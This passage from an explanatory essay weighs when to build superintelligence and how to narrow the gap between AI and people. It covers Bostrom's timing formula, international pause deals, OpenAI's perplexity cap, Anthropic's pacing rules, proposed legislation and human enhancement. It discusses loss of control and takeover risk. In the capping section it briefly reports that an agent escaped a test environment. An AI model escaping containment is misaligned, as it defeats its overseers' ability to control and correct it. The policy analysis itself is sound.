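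"Never" is an easy alternative to beat, so Bostrom also calculates the best time to launch:

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives zero or less, the best time is now. Some of his results are:

| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
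|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 80% | Wait 14.3 years | Wait 13.8 years | Wait 4.6 years |

The yearly falls in risk are relative, so a 20 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent becomes 18 per cent. Very slow progress in reducing it favours an early launch because waiting achieves little, while fast progress means people needn't wait long.

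The model overestimates how many people would die during a short wait. It gives people an average of 40 more years by assuming a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, more than three times the real rate. The real rate is lower because most people now alive are fairly young and will die decades from now. With the real rate, the same formula raises the best delay at a 20 per cent risk from eight months to about eleven years. That is too long, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, but the best delay would still be several years.

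The results also depend on how people value time. In the basic model, with a 50 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year, it is best to launch immediately. If people value each year of life 3 per cent less for every year they wait for it, the best delay becomes 29 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, launching immediately is best again.

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the real system, then slow down as they use up the easy improvements. He therefore recommends developing the capability quickly, then pausing for a few months or years before using it widely, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Kokotajlo's group also wants its main pause to come late, but it would slow development before then as well.

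The comparison with surgery leaves out consent, because whoever launches a superintelligence risks everyone's life, not only their own as a patient does. Bostrom leaves future generations out of his calculation and says that the calculation doesn't by itself support any policy. In a comment under the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he also says he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is correct. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström still reads the paper as mostly a case for rushing. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls such a position "abhorrent" in the present circumstances.

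Concern for humanity as a whole doesn't justify waiting for perfect safety either. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Damon Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of launching AI against the other dangers that build up during a delay. Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish people who want to survive should accept even more risk, so better safety methods might encourage them to launch sooner.

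### Could a slowdown hold people back?

A slowdown could itself curtail human intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares want a global ban on the most advanced AI systems and on research into better AI algorithms. Such a ban would close off a branch of research, as people fear a superintelligence might. But people could repeal a ban they had imposed themselves, provided they kept institutions able to do so. Bostrom worries that a short pause might become permanent, and that the system for enforcing it could push the world towards totalitarian rule.

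A badly designed pause could also increase the danger. If it exempted the armed forces, development might move into secret military projects. If chips and methods kept improving while nobody trained large models, AI could advance suddenly when the pause ended. Kokotajlo's group responds that each side should be able to destroy the computing power the other has added since the deal. If the deal failed, the race would then restart from roughly where it had stopped, instead of with ten or a hundred times as much computing power.

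### Does the case for delay assume that humans matter more?

Barnett thinks the usual case for delaying AI depends on a hidden preference for the human species. According to that case, extinction would prevent an enormous number of possible future lives, so even a tiny cut in the risk seems to justify a long wait. Barnett agrees that this reasoning would apply to an asteroid that left no civilisation behind. But an AI that replaced humanity might fill the galaxy with minds whose lives were worth living. If those lives count equally, a takeover need not destroy the value of the future, and the case for delay is much weaker.

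The remaining concern is the danger to people now alive, who also stand to gain from cures developed with AI. Barnett thinks they have good reason to delay AI if the risk of extinction is above 50 per cent, but that going faster makes more sense for them if it is below about 15 per cent. The choice also depends on how much a delay would lower the risk. In the worked example, where the risk is 15 per cent, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk to 14.3 per cent.

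Defenders of delay can reply that AI successors might feel nothing or care about nothing worthwhile. Barnett accepts that this argument would be coherent but says that its supporters rarely offer evidence, and that an AI civilisation could equally be better than a human one. But if nobody knows which would happen, people have a reason to find out before taking a step they can't reverse. A one in two chance that the successors' lives would be worthless, with no chance that they would be better than human ones, would put half the value of the future at risk. In the example with 1,000 times as many future people, the break-even point would only double, to 0.0015 points. Barnett's best answer is that waiting may teach people little about the values of machines they haven't built, while the deaths during the wait are certain.

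Others accept that they prefer humans and see nothing wrong with it. Barnett asks them whose values they want to protect, since people disagree, and suggests replacing "human values" with "North American values" to hear how partial the argument sounds. Some reasons for delay don't depend on preferring humans. Sparrow would object just as much to a human master, and someone who doesn't want eight billion people to die without their consent need not think that humans are worth more than machines.

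### Would rivals stop too?

Even people who accept the whole argument may think a slowdown would only help their rivals. According to Axios, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in September that America can't pause because "the Chinese won't pause", and that "nothing else matters" if China pulls ahead in AI.

Some Chinese writers instead fear the effects of slowing down. *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* ("We Must Not Be Scared by Silicon Valley's Talk of Braking AI", 2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, argues that a country that slows down while it is behind will never catch up. It also argues that international audits and compulsory standards would use law to entrench the leaders' advantage.

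Both objections apply most strongly to a country that slows down alone. *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026) describes Kokotajlo's plan as an arms control deal, which would let each country take time over safety without fearing that the other would race ahead. Alexander thinks China might welcome such a deal, because an enforced tie is better than losing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also proposes a deal. It admits that America would give up its lead and that inspections might leak secrets, but considers a race even more dangerous.

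Whether a government should prefer a deal depends on how likely it is to lose control of its own AI. Suppose it values winning the race at 100, a deal to proceed carefully together at 50, and either defeat or loss of control at 0. It has a 70 per cent chance of building superintelligence first and a 40 per cent chance of then losing control of it. Racing is worth 0.7 × 0.6 × 100, or 42, which is less than the deal. If the chance of losing control is only 10 per cent, racing is worth 63, which is more than the deal. Kokotajlo makes a similar point about nuclear weapons, which were much less likely than AI to turn on the country that built them.

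A deal would also face ordinary political obstacles. Axios' *First look* (2026) mentions a gridlocked Congress and tensions with China. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that politicians would come to see AI as a race to superintelligence, or that they would leave it in private hands if they did. *Superintelligence soon* dismisses the whole scenario because it finds a key premise absurd.

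Kokotajlo now thinks America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so a slowdown in America would also slow China. That might work for a while, but America would lose more of its lead the longer it waited alone. Bostrom finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive because it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He adds that current leads are only a few months long.

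### Does defence need stronger AI?

Pachocki thinks the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that people will need them for defence. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computers, and he believes people have only a short time to use the best ones to secure power grids, banks and other critical systems. Later models might have to fight rogue AI agents as they attack, or invent protection against engineered diseases.

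Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, finds it circular to answer powerful AI with more powerful AI. The Chinese commentary on 虎嗅网 makes a related complaint, asking how people who can't understand today's models will understand the automated researcher they build to solve that problem. It also predicts that a company that says both that it must be fastest and that everyone should slow down will act only on the first claim.

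This circular problem is easier to solve if we distinguish using a model from training a stronger one. Defenders need to stay ahead of attackers, whose abilities come largely from the same general progress in AI. If every leading developer slowed the training of stronger models, the threat would grow more slowly too, and engineers could meanwhile use existing models to repair software.

This works better for computers than for biology. Kokotajlo thinks attack may be easier than defence in biology, so that even a model nobody improves could help someone start an epidemic. It also fails if somebody keeps training in secret. A stronger model in reserve is a kind of insurance against that, and a government will give it up much more readily if it can inspect its rivals' data centres.

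## Can the gap be limited, by capping AI or by making people smarter?

A slowdown would delay superintelligence, while a cap would limit how far it could exceed people. That limit matters to anyone who, like Sparrow, objects to any mind powerful enough to rule people, whatever its values. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed a cap on 30 November 2026 in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They write that AI should "maximize human empowerment", which they see as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

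### A limit that can rise

Altman and Brockman want the leading AI companies to agree on how far AI may exceed people. The limit would rise as people gained confidence in safety methods and became more capable themselves. Before crossing each threshold, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. For the first threshold, it would have to show that people could still reliably monitor what a model was doing.

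Altman and Brockman warn that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). This is close to Rost's view that oversight fails when the gap is wide enough, whatever the machine's goals. The warning fits awkwardly with the rest of the proposal, because progress in alignment is one of the things that would raise the cap. If researchers solved alignment completely, the cap could rise enough to allow a system that Altman and Brockman fear nobody could control. Requiring every new model, not only those at the first threshold, to pass the monitoring test would avoid this.

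The cap's effect also depends on whether "people" means people working alone or people using AI. An engineer with a good AI assistant can do far more than one without. If that counts as a gain in human capability, each new model raises the limit for the next one, and the cap may never constrain AI. If it doesn't count, human progress can raise the limit only as fast as people's own minds improve.

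### Perplexity as "model IQ"

A cap needs a measure, and OpenAI favours perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". A language model reads text in fragments called tokens. Before each token, it gives a probability to everything that might come next. Perplexity combines the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on that the model gave to the n tokens that actually came:

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n)

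Suppose a model gave the four tokens that came next in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The inverses multiply to 256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4. Its average uncertainty was the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A better model might have given the same tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, for a perplexity of about 2.4. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

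Good prediction also allows good compression, since a computer needs fewer bits to store a token that the model expected. The first model could compress these four tokens into 8 bits and the second into 5. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most modern AI techniques harness the intelligence that comes from training such a predictor on a huge body of text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, used to explain the idea with a detective novel. A reader has to have followed the plot to predict the name that comes after "the murderer is".

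Limiting AI by perplexity has an advantage over the most obvious alternative, capping computing power. Companies keep finding ways to get a better model from the same number of chips, and perplexity reflects those gains. Cotra called it a natural thing to track and set limits on. OpenAI published its own perplexity scores, although they help competitors see where it stands.

The scores are hard to compare between companies, however. If a model's tokens are longer, there are fewer of them and each is harder to predict. In the example above, a model that read the same text as two long tokens and still needed 8 bits would have a perplexity of 16 instead of 4, though it predicted the text equally well. Counting bits per letter would solve that problem, but companies whose training data resembles the test would still have an advantage. OpenAI's figures come from its private code, so outsiders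 can't check them.

Perplexity also measures only pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks this leaves out at least half of what matters. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same score, though GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and is much more capable. OpenAI made most of its progress in those years through training after pretraining and by teaching models to reason before they answer. A company that had reached a perplexity cap could keep improving its models in the same ways.

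Next-token prediction is also a strange way to measure AI "relative to people". In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues had people guess the next token in a text, and the people did worse than a small version of GPT-3. By this measure AI passed people years ago, when it could hardly write a working program.

An AI's power over people depends partly on things that a prediction score doesn't measure. Suppose two companies have models with the same perplexity. One uses its model to answer customers' questions. The other trains its model to pursue long projects, gives it a bank account and runs a million copies. A perplexity cap would treat the two models alike, though only the second looks like a threat to people's control. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score, so regulators would not know at what score the danger begins. Pachocki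 admits some of these weaknesses, and OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other tests.

### No number, no inspector, no penalty

OpenAI has not proposed a figure for the first limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, adds that Altman and Brockman don't say who would check that companies comply or what would happen to those that don't. Faisal notes that they set no timetable and give governments no role. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the essay, argues that the proposal is a fancy way of announcing that there are no limits.

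That criticism is too harsh, because a limit can move and still be a real limit. A building inspector who allows a new floor only after testing the foundations is enforcing a rule, even though the building keeps getting taller. But the inspector has to be able to refuse, and under OpenAI's current plan the companies would have to deny themselves permission to continue.

Suppose a company expects to gain $2 billion by crossing a threshold early and has a one in five chance of getting caught. The penalty would have to exceed $10 billion for cheating to lose money on average. With no inspector, the chance of getting caught is close to zero, and hardly any penalty would be large enough.

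OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a test environment, and it reports that this came "at a real competitive cost". It wants rules that bind every company mainly because such restraint puts it at a disadvantage to its competitors.

Others raised the idea before Altman and Brockman. Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, reports that several speakers at an AI conference in Berkeley in October, whom the conference's rules prevented him from naming, thought it might be necessary to limit how intelligent future systems become. Newton lists other ways to do this, such as restricting the use of the best models in AI research, or limiting a system's computing power and the number of copies it may run. Limits on copies and computing power would come closer to limiting power than a limit on perplexity would. But Newton points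 out that no single company or country could impose such restrictions, and that the enforcement they need doesn't exist yet.

### A speed limit instead

Hours before OpenAI's essay appeared, Anthropic's chief executive published a plan to limit how fast AI improves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects stopping or pausing AI as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He wants laws that require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies, along with limits on the pace of development. He is particularly worried about AI models that build their successors without human involvement, so he suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to improve future ones.

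Anthropic has adopted a milder version. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the company has postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Research continues during the delay, so the training run that starts in January can use methods improved over those six weeks and make up most of the lost time.

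The waiting periods do more, because they slow the process by which each model helps to build the next. Lifland's median estimates, which are very uncertain, assume that companies apply the wait to every new model:

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

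Postponing the training run has benefits beyond the days of delay. Amodei's stated reasons for it were to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. If six weeks of security work prevented one theft, that would matter far more than a delay of two or three days, because a thief with the weights could ignore every rule that binds Anthropic.

Slowing AI development delays the gap without limiting its size. If AI passes people two months later and keeps improving, people end up in the same position two months later. Lifland's group thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore a deal with China, whereas Amodei seems to think careful domestic choices could be enough.

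### Limits in law

Some American legislators want the government to have the power to limit AI. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (2026) outlined one bill on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*. The outline became a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills, including this one. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could test advanced models and block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further on releases by requiring approval for each advanced model.

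Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If METR's time horizon kept growing at its recent pace, it would double five times before the limits applied, from about a week of human work to more than seven months.

California could act sooner. On 7 December the state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that from April 2027 it would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers may use for frontier AI research. It would also make them wait before using a new model for that research. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *RTFB* that the bill could lead to absolute limits on capability, with the government deciding when to move them. Both commentaries support the bill, and Lifland's group has advised one of its sponsors. Unlike OpenAI's proposal, the bill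 includes an inspector and a power to refuse, but it hasn't become law, and California can't bind laboratories in China.

### Choosing among embryos

People could also try to narrow the gap by raising human intelligence. The method closest to ordinary medicine is embryo selection. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and add up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to get a score that partly predicts intelligence. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score.

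Researchers usually state the gain in IQ points, on a scale where the average is 100 and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. IQ tests measure reasoning much better than judgement or character. The expected gain over a randomly chosen embryo is roughly:

gain = 15 × r × i / √2

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and r is how strongly the score correlates with IQ through the genes themselves. The best embryo is i standard deviations above the average of the embryos, where i is 0.56 for two embryos and 1.54 for ten. The formula divides by √2 because siblings differ from each other less than strangers do.

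| Embryos to choose from | Weak score (r = 0.2) | Better score (r = 0.4) | Near the limit (r = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 points | 2.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 10 | 3.3 points | 6.5 points | 11.4 points |
| 100 | 5.3 points | 10.6 points | 18.6 points |

In 2019, Ehud Karavani, Shai Carmi and colleagues estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 2.5 IQ points. The Guardian reported in 2024 that Heliospect, an American company, was promising would-be parents a gain of more than six. Real gains would often be smaller, because many couples have only a few usable embryos and the best one may not lead to a birth. Some variants that raise test scores also raise the chance of autism, so selecting for intelligence could make autism more likely too.

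Larger gains would require repeated selection. Scientists would turn cells from the best embryo into eggs and sperm in the laboratory, make new embryos from them and choose again. Carl Shulman and Bostrom calculated in 2014 that five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos might add as much as 65 IQ points. Researchers have bred healthy mice using eggs grown from skin cells, but the work in humans is at an early stage. In 2025 a team in Oregon made human eggs using skin-cell DNA, but the resulting embryos had abnormal chromosomes.

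No known person is 65 points above what their parents' genes would suggest, so that estimate relies on a linear extrapolation far beyond the data. Genes that each help a little might do harm in such an unusual combination.

### Editing genes and connecting brains

Gene editing would change an embryo's DNA directly instead of choosing among the variants its parents have. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui used the editing tool CRISPR on embryos in 2018, hoping to make children resistant to HIV, and went to prison for it. He changed one gene, whereas intelligence depends on thousands of variants, most of which have very small effects.

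If each edit added 0.2 points, a hundred edits would add 20. But researchers often know only that a variant sits near the one that affects intelligence. If half of their guesses were wrong, the gain would fall to 10 points. The risk of damage would also grow with each edit. If each edit had a 1 per cent chance of doing serious damage, an embryo would have only a 37 per cent chance of getting through a hundred edits without it.

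Editing adults' genes would be far more useful in a race because it would avoid the long wait for children to grow up. But doctors would have to deliver the edits safely to billions of brain cells. Many of the relevant genes may act while the brain is forming, and if so, changing them at 40 would achieve little.

Brain-computer interfaces use electrodes to pick up signals from neurons, and some can stimulate the neurons too. In 2024 researchers at the University of California, Davis, described an implant that turned a paralysed man's attempts to speak into words at about 32 a minute, with 97 per cent accuracy. Musk founded his implant company, Neuralink, partly so that people could keep up with AI, and Altman has co-founded a rival, Merge Labs.

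So far these devices mainly restore abilities that people have lost. The best evidence that they can do more comes from a 2018 experiment in which Robert Hampson and colleagues stimulated the memory centres of epilepsy patients and improved their scores on memory tests by about a third. The gain was narrow, and the patients already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons.

A faster connection between brain and computer might not make anyone think faster, either. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that people act on their thoughts at only about 10 bits a second, whether they are typing, speaking or playing a video game. If the slow part is inside the brain, a faster connection mostly lets the computer do more of the work. Alexander observed that in chess, a human teamed with a computer now adds nothing.

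| Method | Estimated gain | When it could produce new researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best of ten embryos | 2.5 to 7 points | Around 2050 |
| Repeated selection in the laboratory | Tens of points in theory | 2060 or later |
| Editing embryos | Perhaps 10 to 20 points, if it is safe | 2055 or later |
| Editing adults | Unknown, possibly none | Unknown |
| Brain-computer interfaces | No proven gain in reasoning | Unknown |

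The dates are rough guesses. They allow about 25 years for a child to grow up and train, plus time to develop the methods that don't yet work.

### How do the two speeds compare?

Even if every parent used embryo selection, a gain of six IQ points per generation would come to about 2.5 points a decade. Average scores in rich countries rose faster than that during much of the twentieth century, by about three points a decade, probably because of better schooling, food and health.

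Embryo selection would add few very able people at first. Suppose 1 per cent of the world's roughly 130 million annual births followed selection that added six IQ points. Among those 1.3 million children, the number with an ability now found in one person in a thousand would rise from 1,300 to about 4,600. The extra 3,300 would join the 130,000 or so born every year anyway, and they would start work in the 2050s.

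AI is improving much faster. At its present rate, METR's horizon would double more than 80 times in 25 years, which nobody should expect. But even if it doubled only every two years, it would grow about 5,800-fold by the time a child born today turned 25, from a week of human work to more than a century. IQ points and task lengths are different units, so the two gains can't be compared exactly, but no plausible conversion would close a difference this large.

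This matters for OpenAI's cap too. If a regulator found a common scale for human and AI ability, and people improved by 5 per cent in a generation, AI whose ability doubled every 3.6 months would use up the extra allowance in about eight days. For the cap to rise much in the next few decades, almost all of the rise will have to come from confidence in safety methods.

### Should AI stop first?

Yudkowsky and Soares think enhanced people would lose a race against AI. They still want to make people smarter, because they think alignment is too hard for present-day researchers. In their view, the field is full of clever people who convince themselves that their schemes will work. Someone much more intelligent might recognize that a scheme would fail before trying it on a superintelligence, when a mistake could kill everyone. So Yudkowsky and Soares would ban the most advanced AI first, then use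 the time to produce better scientists.

Kokotajlo's plan would give much of the same research to AI systems about as capable as the best humans. These systems would be ready far sooner than enhanced people, and a company could run millions of them. The advantage of enhanced people is that others would understand them better. A woman with an IQ of 170 has a human brain and had a human childhood, so nobody has to wonder whether she has feelings or is hiding inhuman goals. More extreme changes would make people harder to understand, and someone with a hundred edited genes or a computer in her head might want things her parents didn't expect.

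The ban would have to last a long time. Ten years into Kokotajlo's slowdown, children selected as embryos at the start would still be in primary school. At today's death rate, about 17 per cent of people now alive would die during a 25-year wait. Yudkowsky and Soares would accept those deaths because they expect extinction without a ban, but someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent might not.

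Enhanced people might use their abilities to build AI. Without a ban, AI companies could hire them, and alignment research would get no closer to catching up with capabilities research. Even with a ban, each new generation would find it easier to work out how to train a dangerous system on fewer chips, so inspectors would need to improve as well.

### Who would get it first?

The most familiar objection to enhancement is that it would mostly benefit the rich. Heliospect offered to test 100 embryos for up to $50,000, not including IVF. A family that could afford selection in every generation might pull steadily ahead of one that couldn't. Genetic scores also work less well for people without European ancestry, because most participants in the studies behind the scores had European ancestry.

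Public funding would reduce the first problem. Israel already pays for its citizens' IVF until they have two children, and a government could add screening to the service. But funding could not make access equal in countries that have no fertility clinics. Sparrow has raised a different problem with gene editing. If the methods improve every year, each group of enhanced children will soon be out of date and will have to compete for jobs with younger people who have better genes, much as people now fear having to compete with AI.

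Enhancement could also help someone seize power. A government might reserve it for the children of loyal officials, or select for obedience along with intelligence. Implants are more directly dangerous because whoever controls the software might be able to watch users' thoughts or switch off abilities they have come to rely on. A ruling class of enhanced people could dominate everyone else in Pettit's sense, even if it treated them kindly.

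Such a class would be easier to resist than a superintelligence. Its members would need sleep, grow old and take 20 years to replace. They could quarrel or change sides, and nobody could make a million copies of the most loyal one.

### Smarter without being better

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made the most general objection in 2008. They argued that science keeps making it easier for a few people to kill a great many, and that cognitive enhancement would speed this up. Human morality evolved in small groups and is poorly suited to global threats. They concluded that the danger would be a reason against making people more intelligent unless they also became morally better.

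A rough calculation shows how the danger could grow. Suppose one person in ten million would like to cause mass death, and that doing so takes an ability found in one person in a thousand. If the two are unrelated, the expected number of people in the world with both the wish and the ability is about 0.8. Raising everyone's intelligence by 15 points would increase the share of people with the ability from 0.1 to 1.8 per cent, and the expected number with both to about 15.

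The number of people able to stop them rises by the same factor, from 8 million to almost 150 million. The extra defenders help a great deal against most crimes. Persson and Savulescu's warning is strongest for engineered diseases, where one successful attack could outweigh a thousand failed ones.

The philosopher John Harris replied that intelligence is a large part of morality, because people who reason better can see through prejudice and foresee whom their actions will hurt. He also feared that directly altering moral feelings would take away the freedom to do wrong. Persson and Savulescu don't deny that reasoning helps, but a clever person can understand whom a plan will hurt and carry it out anyway. However, nobody has a treatment that reliably makes people care more about strangers.

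A chatbot can already give expert help to someone with no special ability, decades before any enhanced child could design a weapon. While chatbots can do this, enhancement adds little to the risk that Persson and Savulescu described. Under the long ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want, enhancement would again become one of the main ways dangerous knowledge grows, and a government enforcing the ban might feel obliged to watch its cleverest citizens as closely as its data centres.
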